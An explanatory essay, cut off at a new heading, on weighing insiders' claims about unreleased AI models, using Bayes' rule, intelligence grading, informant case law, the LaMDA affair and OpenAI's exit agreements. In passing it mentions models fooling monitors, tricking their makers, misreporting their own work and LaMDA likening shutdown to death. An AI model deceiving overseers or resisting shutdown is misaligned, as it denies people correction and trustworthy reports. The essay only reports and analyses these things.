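# Judging What Insiders Say About Unreleased AI Systems

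## What insiders claim about unreleased AI, and how a statement becomes evidence

An unreleased model is an AI system that a company has built but not made available to the public. Companies that build advanced AI often have one that is more capable than anything they sell. Apart from company announcements, most of what the public hears about these models comes from insiders, meaning current or former employees, contractors, board members and testers with access the public lacks. Some speak under their own names, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in September 2026. Many more talk to reporters anonymously.

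*Anonymous Sources*, a database maintained by the AI Whistleblowing Initiative (AIWI), covers 30 selected anonymous cases between March 2025 and February 2026, 16 of them about AI safety. AIWI documented more anonymous disclosures in one year than named cases in nearly a decade. Some had large effects. After Reuters reported in August 2025 on an internal Meta policy about chatbots and children, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies and the US Senate opened an investigation.

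So legislators, reporters and voters act on claims they cannot test. They have to decide how much a statement from someone with access should change their minds. This problem is much older than AI, and probability theory, military intelligence and the philosophy of testimony all have tools for it that apply fairly well here.

### Why outsiders cannot check

A company can use a model internally for months before anyone outside has access to it. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development before it released GPT-4. More recently, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), OpenAI seems to have used GPT-5.5 in-house before releasing it, Anthropic seems to have done the same with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and a company may use a model internally without ever releasing it.

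In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants clearly addressed whether companies would release models capable of doing AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and 20% expected a public release. One participant said a company could save money by using a large model to train cheaper ones and selling only those, which would also stop competitors from copying the large model through its answers.

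Releasing an AI system gives outsiders evidence about it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that when a system is public, users report faults, researchers run their own analyses, journalists write about it and competitors look for weaknesses, while internal use "generates no such signals". If an insider says that a public chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, thousands of people can test the claim the same afternoon, but outsiders can't test it if only employees have access to the model.

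Reformers' requests for disclosure show most clearly how much AI companies keep private. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists examples, including how internal models score on a few relevant benchmarks, how long they run without human steering, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, whether the company has tried to make a model fool its own monitors, and roughly how many employees have access. An outsider who hears an alarming claim would want most of these facts, but companies have no standard procedure for reporting them. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and submit quarterly summaries, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a description of how a model has been used, including in development. Neither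 specifies what a company must disclose about internal use or what it must make public.

Charnock and colleagues also use "internally deployed" for any model that does sensitive work inside a company, even if customers can use it too. A listener should therefore find out whether an insider's "internal model" is a system that nobody outside the company has or a public one that staff use internally.

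Outsiders do learn some things about unreleased systems. Before release, Anthropic published benchmark results for its Mythos model and reported a marked jump in its hacking ability. David Rein of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities. In both cases, though, Anthropic decided what outsiders could see. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* argues that whistleblowers are probably the only way for the public to learn whether companies apply their voluntary safety standards. That is a little too strong given METR's work, but it holds for whatever a company would rather not show an evaluator.

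### Five kinds of claim

Insiders usually run their claims together, and a single sentence in an interview can contain three or four. A listener has to separate them, because evidence that would settle one may be irrelevant to another.

Some claims concern what a model did in a test. In May 2025 anonymous Meta engineers described Llama 4 Behemoth, a large model that Meta had not released, as not ready, and AIWI lists the case as a model that failed internally. The relevant evidence for a claim like this is the test records, including the scores, the logs, the exact version of the model and the instructions it received. A score means little without the version and the instructions, because a later version may do better and a different prompt may change the result. The same reports alleged that Meta had submitted a specially optimised variant to public benchmarks instead of the model it offered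 to the public. Outsiders could partly check this allegation by running the public model on the same benchmarks and comparing the scores.

Claims about how the company behaved have to be proved differently, with dates, emails, policies and witnesses. In April 2025 eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that the company had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days, and that testers had worked on earlier versions than the ones it released. One of the eight had tested OpenAI's o3 model. Testing schedules could confirm these claims, as could an outside organisation that took part, but experiments on o3 could not. AIWI records that METR corroborated the account. Documents can settle such claims outright. In the chatbot case the source was an anonymous Meta employee, and the evidence was a 200-page internal document that Meta confirmed was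 real. Most of AIWI's sixteen safety cases are about conduct, and only Behemoth is mainly about how an unreleased model performed.

An insider may also report what colleagues privately believe. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that, according to more than two dozen unnamed people, many employees no longer think their companies can safely release their newest models. Evidence for this claim could come from a staff survey, an internal poll, a signed letter, or at least a rough estimate of how many employees hold the belief and in which teams. Even an exact count would establish only that the belief is common, and judging whether it is right would still require the test records.

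Forecasts are harder to judge. One researcher told Mills that if companies go on making models smarter, the models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Access helps a forecaster, who may have seen a trend that outsiders have not, but an insider who can speak with authority about last month's test can't do so about next year. The listener needs the reasoning, the trend data and, where one exists, the forecaster's record on earlier predictions. The researcher's forecast is also conditional, so it will never be tested if companies stop making models smarter. None of AIWI's sixteen cases is a forecast, perhaps because they are disclosures about things that had already happened.

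The last kind of claim is a value judgement. In July 2025 xAI employees called the behaviour of Grok, their company's chatbot, "inexcusable" after it had spread antisemitic views. Grok was public, so everyone could already see the behaviour, and the employees added a verdict. Logs cannot show whether the behaviour was inexcusable, because that depends on what a company owes its users. An outsider can judge that about as well as an engineer can. The verdict still gives a little factual information, because people who knew how the episode came about evidently did not think the explanation excused it.

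The statement "this model is too dangerous to release" combines a claim about what the model did in tests, a forecast of what people would do with it, and a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Two insiders who read the same test report can disagree about the whole statement without either being dishonest or misinformed. The listener should weigh the three parts separately.

### How much a statement should move a listener

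For the factual parts there is a rule. It goes back to Thomas Bayes, an English minister and mathematician of the eighteenth century, and it is simplest in terms of odds. Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. Write C for the claim and S for the event that the insider makes the statement. Then:

odds of C after hearing S = odds of C before hearing S × [ P(S if C is true) ÷ P(S if C is false) ]

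The part in square brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the statement is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. The probability of C given S equals P(S if C is true) × P(C) ÷ P(S), and the probability of not-C given S has the same form. Dividing the first by the second cancels P(S), the overall probability that the insider would make the statement. This helps because nobody knows that probability.

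Suppose an employee says that a company cut short the safety tests of an unreleased model. The listener had thought this claim 10% likely to be true. The listener estimates that the employee would make it with probability 0.6 if it were true, since fear or a contract might well keep the employee quiet, and with probability 0.15 if it were false, through a misunderstanding, an exaggeration or a grudge. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.15 = 4, so the odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 4/13, or about 31%.

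Counting gives the same answer. Suppose there are 1,000 situations like this one. In 100 of them the company cut the tests short, and the employee says so in 60 of those. In the other 900 it did not, but the employee makes the accusation anyway in 135. The accusation is therefore made in 195 situations and is true in 60 of them.

Many people find 31% low for a witness who is four times as likely to speak when the claim is true as when it is false. It is low because false situations were much more common to begin with. The figure is also sensitive to the 0.15, as the table shows with everything else held fixed.

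| Probability of the statement if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim after the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 60 | 87% |
| 0.05 | 12 | 57% |
| 0.15 | 4 | 31% |
| 0.30 | 2 | 18% |
| 0.45 | 1.3 | 13% |
| 0.60 | 1 | 10% |

At 0.60, the employee is as likely to make the accusation when it is false as when it is true, so hearing it should not change the listener's belief. Beyond that point, the accusation would be slight evidence that it is false.

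If the employee were certain to speak up when the claim was true, the 0.6 would become 1. With the 0.15 unchanged, the ratio would be 6.7 and the probability that the claim is true would be about 43%, at most. Lowering the chance of a false alarm could raise that probability almost to certainty. So the most useful question about an insider's statement is how easily it could have come about if the claim were false.

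A statement that tests were cut short is much stronger evidence when it comes from a particular engineer who ran them than when the listener knows only that somebody at the company said so. If each of a firm's 2,000 employees has a 1 in 2,000 chance of raising this alarm mistakenly, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Even if somebody were sure to speak when the claim was true, the alarm would be at most 1.6 times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. A listener who had thought the claim 10% likely would then end no higher than 15%. Large companies will produce some false alarms simply because of their size, and newspapers do not interview the employees who noticed nothing.

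Silence is also evidence, by the same arithmetic. In the original example, the employee stays quiet with probability 0.4 if the claim is true and 0.85 if it is false, so hearing nothing should lower the listener's estimate from 10% to about 5%. But if contracts or fear make speaking rare in either case, say with probability 0.05 if the claim is true and 0.01 if it is false, silence lowers the estimate only to 9.6%.

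Listeners will disagree about the initial 10%, and the rule does not determine where they should start. After the same statement, someone who began at 1% ends at 4%, and someone who began at 50% ends at 80%. Both have updated correctly. They agree about the employee's honesty and disagree about how AI companies usually behave, so arguing about honesty would not resolve their disagreement. All these numbers are invented, and the results are too rough to quote to a decimal place. Writing them down is still useful because it shows which guesses the conclusion depends on.

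### Grading the source and the information separately

During the Second World War, the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division devised a cruder tool for this problem, a two-part grade for incoming reports, and NATO still uses a version of it. A letter grades source reliability, or how trustworthy the speaker is, and a number grades information credibility, or how believable the particular claim is.

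| Letter | The source | Number | The information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

A report graded B4 comes from a usually reliable source but looks doubtful, while one graded E1 comes from a known liar but independent sources have confirmed it.

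The two grades rest on different evidence. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, explained that the letter mainly reflects experience with the source, as an estimate of how often its reports turn out to be true. The number reflects how probable the reported fact is, given all the other available information. An analyst who lets the letter set the number will give too much credit to a false rumour passed on by an honest engineer, and too little to a genuine document from a bitter ex-employee.

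Bayes' rule gives a further reason to judge the number separately from the letter. The number corresponds roughly to the odds before the statement, and the letter helps to fix the likelihood ratio, which the rule multiplies by those odds. An analyst who raises the number because the source is trustworthy, and then gives the report extra weight for its letter, counts the source's reliability twice.

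People find it hard to keep the two scales separate in practice. Samet tested 37 US Army captains who were finishing an intelligence course. About a quarter treated the scales as independent, and the rest treated a good letter as a sign of a good number. They also disagreed widely about what probability a given grade stood for. Samet described an Army field exercise from the 1960s in which 87% of the graded reports carried matching pairs such as A1, B2 or C3, and B2 alone accounted for 74%. Later research found that analysts give less stable answers when the grades point in opposite directions, as in A5 or E1, and Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) set out to examine the effect with larger samples, 74 intelligence analysts and 175 non-experts. This difficulty is a real weakness of the system, because separate scales are most useful when the grades differ. Samet suggested replacing the pair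 with one number for the likelihood that a report is true, based on everything known, including the source's record, which is in effect the result of Bayes' rule.

The most useful grades for insiders at AI companies may be F and 6. Most insiders speak publicly only once, so they have no track record and their reliability is graded F. When a claim concerns a kind of system that nobody outside has seen, there is often nothing to compare it with, and the information is graded 6. An F means that the listener has no basis for judging the source, not that the source is worse than an E. The right response is to look for a basis in the speaker's job, documents and other witnesses. The information can get a better grade while the source stays at F, as happened with the account of OpenAI's shortened tests. Readers of the Financial Times could not grade eight unnamed people, though the reporters presumably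 could, but METR's corroboration moved the information towards 1. The forecast that models will learn to trick their makers stays at F6, and the verdict "inexcusable" does not belong on the scale.

Samet also questioned whether a report should be rated 1, the top of the number scale, when a few sources confirm one another but what they all report is wildly improbable.

### Hume's objection, and a reply

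The philosopher David Hume gave the classic treatment of improbable reports in the chapter on miracles in his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He argued that we trust witnesses because experience has taught us that they are usually right, but experience also teaches us that some events hardly ever happen. When a witness reports such an event, these two lessons conflict. Hume concluded that testimony could establish a miracle only if "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event. By the same reasoning, the more unlikely a claim is, the stronger the testimony it needs.

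On a common reading, this is Bayes' rule in words. A claim becomes more likely true than false only when the likelihood ratio outweighs the initial odds against it. The ratio has to exceed 9 for a claim that starts at 10%, 99 for one that starts at 1%, and 999 for one that starts at 0.1%. The employee's statement in the example above has a ratio of 4, which is too low for any of these. An insider who reports that a model did something no known model has done should expect listeners to demand more evidence than they would for a missed deadline, because the claim is much less likely at the outset.

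Hume wrote of an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts he heard of frost. Hume thought the prince had reasoned justly, since nothing in his experience resembled it. But the prince was wrong, and his experience of a warm country was weak evidence about cold ones. Similarly, when an outsider who has used only public models says "I have never seen a model do that," this is weak evidence about models the outsider has had no chance to see. Hume's principle still holds, but the starting probability of an insider's claim should be higher than experience with released systems alone would suggest.

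Richard Price, the Welsh minister and philosopher who had prepared Bayes' essay for publication, made a more fundamental reply in 1767. He argued that we rightly believe very improbable reports all the time. When a newspaper prints the winning number in a lottery, nobody thinks it is probably a misprint, even though the odds against that number were enormous and newspapers sometimes make mistakes.

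Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets and a newspaper reports the winning number correctly 90% of the time. It prints 79. If 79 won, the chance of this report was 0.9. If another number won, the newspaper had to make a mistake (0.1) and print 79 rather than one of the other 998 wrong numbers, so the chance was 0.1 ÷ 999. The likelihood ratio is 8,991, which raises the odds that 79 won from 1:999 to 9:1. The reader should believe the report with 90% confidence, the same as the newspaper's usual reliability. Now suppose the report comes from the man who holds ticket 79, who is also right 90% of the time but names his own ticket whenever he reports falsely. The ratio drops to 9, and the probability that he won is below 1%.

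Price was right that a low starting probability does not by itself make a report unbelievable. But his lottery example works because some number had to win, and a mistaken report could have given any of hundreds of other numbers. Defenders of Hume can answer that a miracle report, unlike a lottery report, has to compete with the possibility that nothing unusual happened. Reports about unreleased models can be of either kind. If a company is known to have run a test, the model got some score, and an insider who says it was 37% deserves about as much belief as that insider generally does, however unlikely 37 was beforehand. If the insider says the model did something unprecedented, the main alternative is that it didn't, and Hume's demand applies in full, however vivid the story.

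## What an insider was in a position to know

When an insider reports something no public model has done, much of the doubt is about how the insider found out. The person may have seen it, read a report, heard about it from a colleague, or inferred it from other facts. Courts call this the speaker's basis of knowledge. It is often easier to establish than honesty, because a reader can learn a good deal about it from a job title, a date and the answers to a few follow-up questions.

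### Levels of access

The closest access is to training runs and weights. A training run is the long computation in which a model learns from data, and the weights are the numbers adjusted during that run, which determine how the model behaves. Someone with this access can run the model and knows which version is which. Someone who sees only evaluation results has scores and perhaps transcripts, and depends on whoever designed the test. Internal chat shows what colleagues thought and when, but it mixes results with guesses and jokes. People in decision meetings know what executives were told and what they chose, but not always whether the information was accurate. The most distant source is hearsay, which anyone with friends at the company can pick up.

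An engineer can know a model's weights well and not know why the company delayed its launch. The table is a rough guide to what five jobs normally involve. Companies differ, and some close sensitive projects to most of their staff, so a listener still has to ask what a particular insider was in a position to know.

| Post | Usually sees directly | Usually learns from others |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining researcher, who works on the first and largest stage of training | Progress of the training run, early scores, the model itself | Later safety tests, reasons for release decisions |
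| Safety evaluator | Prompts, transcripts and scores from the tests they ran | Whether the released version was the one they tested, what executives did with the results |
| Policy researcher | Draft policies, summaries of results, internal debate | Raw results, technical causes |
| Board member | Presentations, votes, executives' answers to questions | Nearly everything about the model |
| Outside tester | The model, through a limited interface and for a limited time | Training, other tests, internal debate |

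One of the eight people who described OpenAI's shortened tests to the Financial Times had tested o3. That person could say first-hand how long the testing took, but would not have learned from testing the model why the company was in a hurry.

Employers use the same point in their own defence. After Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked Facebook's documents in 2021, the company stressed how narrow her job had been. Access also limits what a person can rule out. Jacob Coxon's statement that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety is evidence only about the parts of the company he could see.

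Second-hand claims also lose accuracy as people repeat them. If each person repeats a story accurately nine times in ten, it has about a 73% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of being intact after three retellings. People are most likely to drop the dull details that a test score depends on, such as the model's version and its instructions.

### Two tests for informants

American police normally need a warrant to search a home, and the magistrate who issues it must find probable cause, roughly a fair probability that evidence of a crime is there. The police often rely on an informant whom the magistrate never meets, so the magistrate is in much the same position as an outsider reading about an unreleased model.

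In *Aguilar v. Texas* (1964), two Houston officers had sworn that they had "received reliable information from a credible person" about drugs in Aguilar's house. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was too little. A magistrate had to learn some of the circumstances from which the informant concluded that the drugs were there, and some of the circumstances that led the police to think the informant credible or the information reliable. Lawyers call the two parts of this test basis of knowledge and veracity. The officers had not claimed that their source spoke from personal knowledge, so the magistrate could not tell whether the source knew about the drugs or only suspected.

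The U.S. Supreme Court applied the test more strictly in *Spinelli v. United States* (1969). An FBI informant had reported that William Spinelli was taking bets over two telephones and had given the numbers. Agents had followed Spinelli to an apartment, and the telephone company confirmed that the two lines were there. The Court still found the tip inadequate. The FBI had not explained why the informant was reliable, whether he had seen Spinelli at work or placed a bet with him, or, if he had heard the story from others, why they were reliable. Enough detail could have made up for a missing explanation. In a 1959 case, an informant had described the train a drug courier would take and the clothes he would wear, and a magistrate could infer that someone who knew so much had learned it in a reliable way. The tip about Spinelli had so little detail that it might have come from "an offhand remark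 heard at a neighborhood bar".

The U.S. Supreme Court abandoned the two-part test in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983). In May 1978, police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, received an anonymous letter about a local couple, Sue and Lance Gates. The writer said that Sue would drive to Florida on 3 May and that Lance would fly down a few days later and drive the car back full of drugs. A detective found that Lance had booked a flight for 5 May. Federal agents watched him fly to West Palm Beach, spend the night in a room registered to his wife, and drive north the next morning with a woman. When the couple reached home, police searched the car and found about 350 pounds of marijuana.

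The Illinois courts threw the evidence out because the letter failed both parts of the test. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the letter alone was not enough, but held that a magistrate should weigh the totality of the circumstances, and that strength on one part could compensate for weakness on the other. Even if an informant's motives are doubtful, his tip deserves more weight if he describes the wrongdoing in detail and says he saw it himself. The letter also gained weight once its predictions came true, since probably only the Gateses or someone they trusted knew their travel plans, and such a person might well know about the drugs. The letter was wrong that Sue would fly home, since she drove, but the Court did not require informants to be infallible. In dissent, Justice Brennan wanted to keep some assurance that an honest or credible person had obtained the information in a reliable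 way.

The searches in *Aguilar* and *Spinelli* found the evidence that convicted the two men, so a tip can fail a sensible test and still be true. But the cases can't show how often poorly supported tips are wrong, because a defendant has little reason to challenge a search that found nothing.

Suppose a reporter covering an AI company receives an unsigned message: "The new model failed its biological weapons evaluation, and management changed the test so that it would pass." Under the two-part test, this is almost no evidence, because the reporter knows neither who sent the message nor how the sender found out.

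Suppose the sender adds: "I ran the test on 3 March. The model answered 41 of the 60 questions correctly, and our limit was 30. On 9 March my manager removed 20 questions, and the next run gave 27." This satisfies the first part of the test because it is a detailed account by someone who claims to have been there. The second part still fails because the sender is anonymous, and a strict reader of *Spinelli* would look for independent support. Under *Gates*, the reporter can give the detail some weight before checking it.

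Suppose also that the sender predicts that the company will publish its system card, the report on the model's tests and risks, on 20 March, and that the card will describe a 40-question test. Both predictions come true. Hundreds of employees may have known the date, so the first prediction shows little more than that the sender works there. Perhaps a dozen knew the number of questions, so the second puts the sender close to the test. Neither confirms why the manager removed 20 questions, which may simply have been bad. The reasoning in *Gates* depends on the same few people knowing both the detail that was confirmed and the one that matters. When the company is large, a listener should ask how many people knew each detail.

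Bayes' rule gives some support to both sides of the legal argument. Suppose that when a claim is false, an insider has a 2% chance of making it as a lie and a 10% chance of making it by mistake, for a total of 12%. If the insider would make the claim 60% of the time when it is true, the likelihood ratio is 5. A perfectly honest insider with the same poor view of events has a ratio of 6. If the original insider had instead watched the events, cutting the chance of a mistake to 1%, the ratio would be 20. For a claim that starts at 10%, these ratios raise the probability to 36%, 40% and 69%. So honesty cannot make up for much ignorance, which favours the older test. But evidence of both honesty and knowledge can, such as a long record of correct reports or a prediction that only a well-placed person could make, and the Court in *Gates* was right to let magistrates count it.

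### The 2019 dispute over first-hand knowledge

Second-hand evidence became the subject of a national argument in the United States in 2019. That August an intelligence officer complained to Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for US intelligence agencies, that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The officer acknowledged not witnessing most of the events and cited other officials' accounts. Trump and his supporters dismissed the complaint as hearsay, and some claimed that Atkinson's office had recently dropped a rule requiring first-hand knowledge.

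Atkinson's office replied on 30 September that the law had never required a person filing such a complaint to have first-hand information. The officer had used a form dating from May 2018 and had ticked the boxes for both direct knowledge and information from other employees. The critics had some basis for their objection, because guidance accompanying the older form said the office needed first-hand information before it could find a complaint credible. The office was rewriting that guidance because people could misread it as a condition for filing. It also said it had done its own preliminary review before judging the complaint credible. By the time of the reply, the White House had released its record of the call between the two presidents, which matched the complaint on the main points.

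Atkinson could accept a second-hand complaint as a starting point because he had the power to look for first-hand evidence. A reporter with several contacts at an AI company can also look for it, though in a more limited way. A reader who sees a second-hand claim in an article usually can't, and has to rely on whatever checking the reporter describes.

### Seeing something and knowing what it is

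Even a first-hand witness may not understand what they saw. One of the rulings that the U.S. Supreme Court criticised in *Gates* as too rigid concerned an informant who had seen white powder in a house. He had often seen cocaine, and a man in the house had told him that this was cocaine, but an Illinois court rejected the warrant because nobody had explained how he could tell the powder from sugar or salt. The Supreme Court's criticism was reasonable, because the informant had relevant experience and had been told what the powder was. But the Illinois court had noticed a real difference between having access to something and having the expertise to identify it.

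The difference between witnessing behaviour and explaining it matters more with AI models because even experts disagree about what their behaviour means. A policy researcher may read a transcript in which a model gives a false account of its own work, and call it lying. An evaluator who has read thousands of transcripts may know that the model often loses track of long tasks and could have made a mistake. The policy researcher is more reliable about what the transcript says than about why the model said it. A professor who has never used the model may be better at explaining a transcript than the employee who leaked it.

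A forecast also needs to be separated from the observations behind it. Suppose an insider has seen three successive models score 20%, 35% and 50% on a test of hacking skill, and warns that the next will score 65%. The insider's access provided the three scores and perhaps some information about the next model, such as how much computing power the company plans to use. But the 65% forecast assumes that the trend will continue, and an outsider with the same information could judge that assumption equally well.

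### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Google's LaMDA, a system for building chatbots, was not available to the public in 2022. Blake Lemoine, a software engineer who had been at Google for seven years, had direct access to it. According to *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022), he had moved to its Responsible AI organisation and in autumn 2021 began talking to LaMDA to test whether it used discriminatory or hateful language. When he raised religion, he noticed that the chatbot's answers turned to its own rights and personhood, and he pursued the subject.

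In April 2022 Lemoine sent Google executives a memo, *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, presenting an interview that he and a collaborator had conducted. LaMDA's answers included statements that it was a person, that it meditated every day, and that being turned off would be like death. Two senior Google staff, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Jen Gennai, investigated his claims and rejected them. In June Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy. By then he had invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoken to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee. He took his story to the Washington Post and published the interview, and Google eventually dismissed him (Mind Matters News, *Can AI Ever Be Sentient?*, 2024).

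AI researchers almost unanimously rejected Lemoine's conclusion that LaMDA was sentient, according to *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient' is ridiculous* (Kahn, 2022). Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of current AI methods, explained that LaMDA predicted patterns in language and had learned from transcripts of human conversations, so it was no surprise that it could imitate them. Few people seem to have questioned Lemoine's sincerity. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-head of Google's Ethical AI team, used to introduce him to new colleagues as "Google's conscience". But when she read a shortened version of his memo, she saw a computer program, not a person.

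Lemoine's access gave outsiders good reason to believe a narrow claim, that LaMDA had produced these answers. He had typed questions into an internal chat page and received answers on 28 March 2022, and his collaborator had done the same on 30 March. Lemoine gave the times of the conversations so that colleagues could check the logs, and he linked to the full transcripts.

Lemoine's interview with LaMDA did not support a claim about any particular model, because the chat page offered a persona called "OG LaMDA" and hid which models were behind it. Lemoine referred readers to a colleague who could find out. He and his collaborator had also assembled the interview from nine conversations, sometimes changing the order of the exchanges and joining several answers into one. In the public version, *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, Lemoine (2022) told readers that he and his collaborator had combined several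 sessions and had edited their own prompts but never LaMDA's responses. That is accurate about the wording, but it omits that they had joined some of the answers.

His questions are a bigger problem. Near the start, he told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. When Tiku asked LaMDA, in her own words, whether it ever thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine said she had never treated it like a person, so it had acted like the robot he thought she wanted. If he was right, LaMDA adapted its answers to the questioner's expectations and would have told him it was sentient whether or not it was, so the interview provides almost no evidence of sentience.

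More access would not have settled whether LaMDA was sentient, either. Lemoine told NPR that he had never had access to the parts of the system that might show what LaMDA was doing when it claimed to meditate (Michigan Public, *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient' thinks a chatbot has a soul*, 2022). In his interview with LaMDA, he had explained to it that nobody knew how to find feelings among a network's billions of weights. He was more careful than the headlines when he wrote in his memo that "we can't answer that question definitively at this point". He told Tiku that he had concluded as a priest, not as a scientist, that LaMDA was a person, and had then tried to find experiments to prove it.

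Lemoine also made a claim that got far less attention. LaMDA's chat page listed models called Cat and Dino, and he said Google was testing them for talking to children. Google's spokesman replied that no part of LaMDA was being tested for that purpose and that the models were internal research demonstrations. This was an ordinary factual dispute about an unreleased product, and a project plan or an email might have settled it. Lemoine's job gave him an advantage over outsiders on this question, but very little on sentience, the claim that made him famous.

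### Working among believers

Some sceptics discount insiders as a group. They argue that people who expect AI to become extremely powerful are more likely to take jobs at AI companies, where they spend their days with others who expect the same, so their alarm reflects what they already believed. Some researchers in Kahn's account of the LaMDA affair made a version of this argument, blaming companies for inflated claims about their technology. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had tweeted that February that the large models of the day "may be slightly conscious". Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, implied that such talk encouraged people to see minds in chatbots, while Miles Brundage of OpenAI did not think his company's statements had contributed.

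The reactions of other Google staff count against the objection. Hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA, and according to the company nobody else claimed that it seemed alive. Agüera y Arcas had just written in the Economist that neural networks were moving towards consciousness and that he "felt the ground shift" when he talked to LaMDA. If enthusiasm were enough to lead someone to Lemoine's conclusion, he should have been easy to persuade, yet he rejected it. This evidence is only moderately strong, because Google had a commercial interest in avoiding alarm and employees who agreed with Lemoine had reason to keep quiet.

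The objection applies most strongly to forecasts and interpretations. Suppose 70% of a company's staff would call its next model dangerous even if it were safe, and 80% would if it were dangerous. Hearing one of them call it dangerous has a likelihood ratio of 1.14, which raises a 10% probability that the model is dangerous to about 11%. The objection applies much less to a report that the model answered 41 of 60 questions, because a gloomy outlook does not change the count. A person's outlook can still affect what they test and which results they mention, as Lemoine's questions to LaMDA show, so the listener needs the prompts as well as the answers.

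Insiders can reply that outsiders, like Hume's Indian prince, have not seen what insiders have seen. That is a good reason to take insiders' observations seriously, but a weaker defence of their interpretations, because an outsider who received the same logs could interpret them too. When the company won't release the logs, the listener has only the interpretations, and learns more from an employee who joined as a sceptic and changed their mind after a particular test than from one who was already alarmed when they joined.

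## Contracts and laws that limit what an insider may say

Someone who watched a test and understood the result may still be unable to describe it in public. AI companies normally have employees sign a contract before showing them anything secret, and some have asked departing employees to sign another. These contracts can make a warning vaguer or prevent it altogether.

### Secrets and criticism

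A confidentiality agreement, also called a non-disclosure agreement or NDA, forbids people to reveal information they learned at work. In the case of the imaginary engineer whose manager removed 20 questions from a biological weapons test, the agreement would stop the engineer from publishing the model's 41 correct answers, and probably from mentioning the test at all. It would not stop the engineer from calling the company careless or discussing anything the company had already published.

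A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even when it contains no confidential information, but allows praise. An engineer who signed one could not call the company careless, even when commenting on a newspaper article. Someone who has also signed a confidentiality agreement can say little about the company in public except praise that reveals no secrets.

Trade-secret law applies even to people who have signed nothing. In US federal law, a trade secret is information that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect and that has economic value because others do not know it. A model's weights clearly qualify, and a company could argue that an unreleased model's test results do too, but an opinion about the company's character does not. Someone who reveals a trade secret risks a lawsuit and, in serious cases, prosecution. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 makes an exception for people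 who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. If the test logs pointed to an offence, the engineer could therefore take them to a lawyer, but the exception would not cover sending them to a newspaper.

Courts often refuse to enforce a contract against someone who has reported a crime to the authorities. But an employee has to decide whether to speak long before any court rules, so even an unenforceable clause can keep people quiet.

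### OpenAI's exit agreement

On 17 May 2024, Vox journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement with confidentiality and non-disparagement provisions. It barred them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, meaning company shares they had already earned. Equity often makes up most of an OpenAI employee's pay, and Piper estimated that a typical departing employee's equity was worth millions of dollars. A few people, including the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign anyway.

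OpenAI told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his post, in which he said he was embarrassed and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

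Piper then published company documents that carried Altman's signature and gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity. The documents show that the power was real and that he had approved it, at least formally. They do not prove that he knew about it, because executives sometimes sign papers they have not read closely. His defence that OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares may well be true, but the threat of losing them could still keep former employees from speaking.

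On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company confirmed it was releasing "a majority" of past employees from their non-disparagement agreements. The release covered agreements that bound only the employee, but not those in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

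Outsiders could not tell whether anyone had been left out. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI Fallout*, a commenter suspected that some prominent safety researchers had not received the message, and pointed out that anyone still under the contract could not say so. This was a guess, with no evidence that OpenAI had skipped anybody, but the secrecy clause that hid the original agreements would also hide any gaps in the release. Even the people OpenAI did release still had to keep its confidential information to themselves.

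### The Right to Warn letter and the complaint to the SEC

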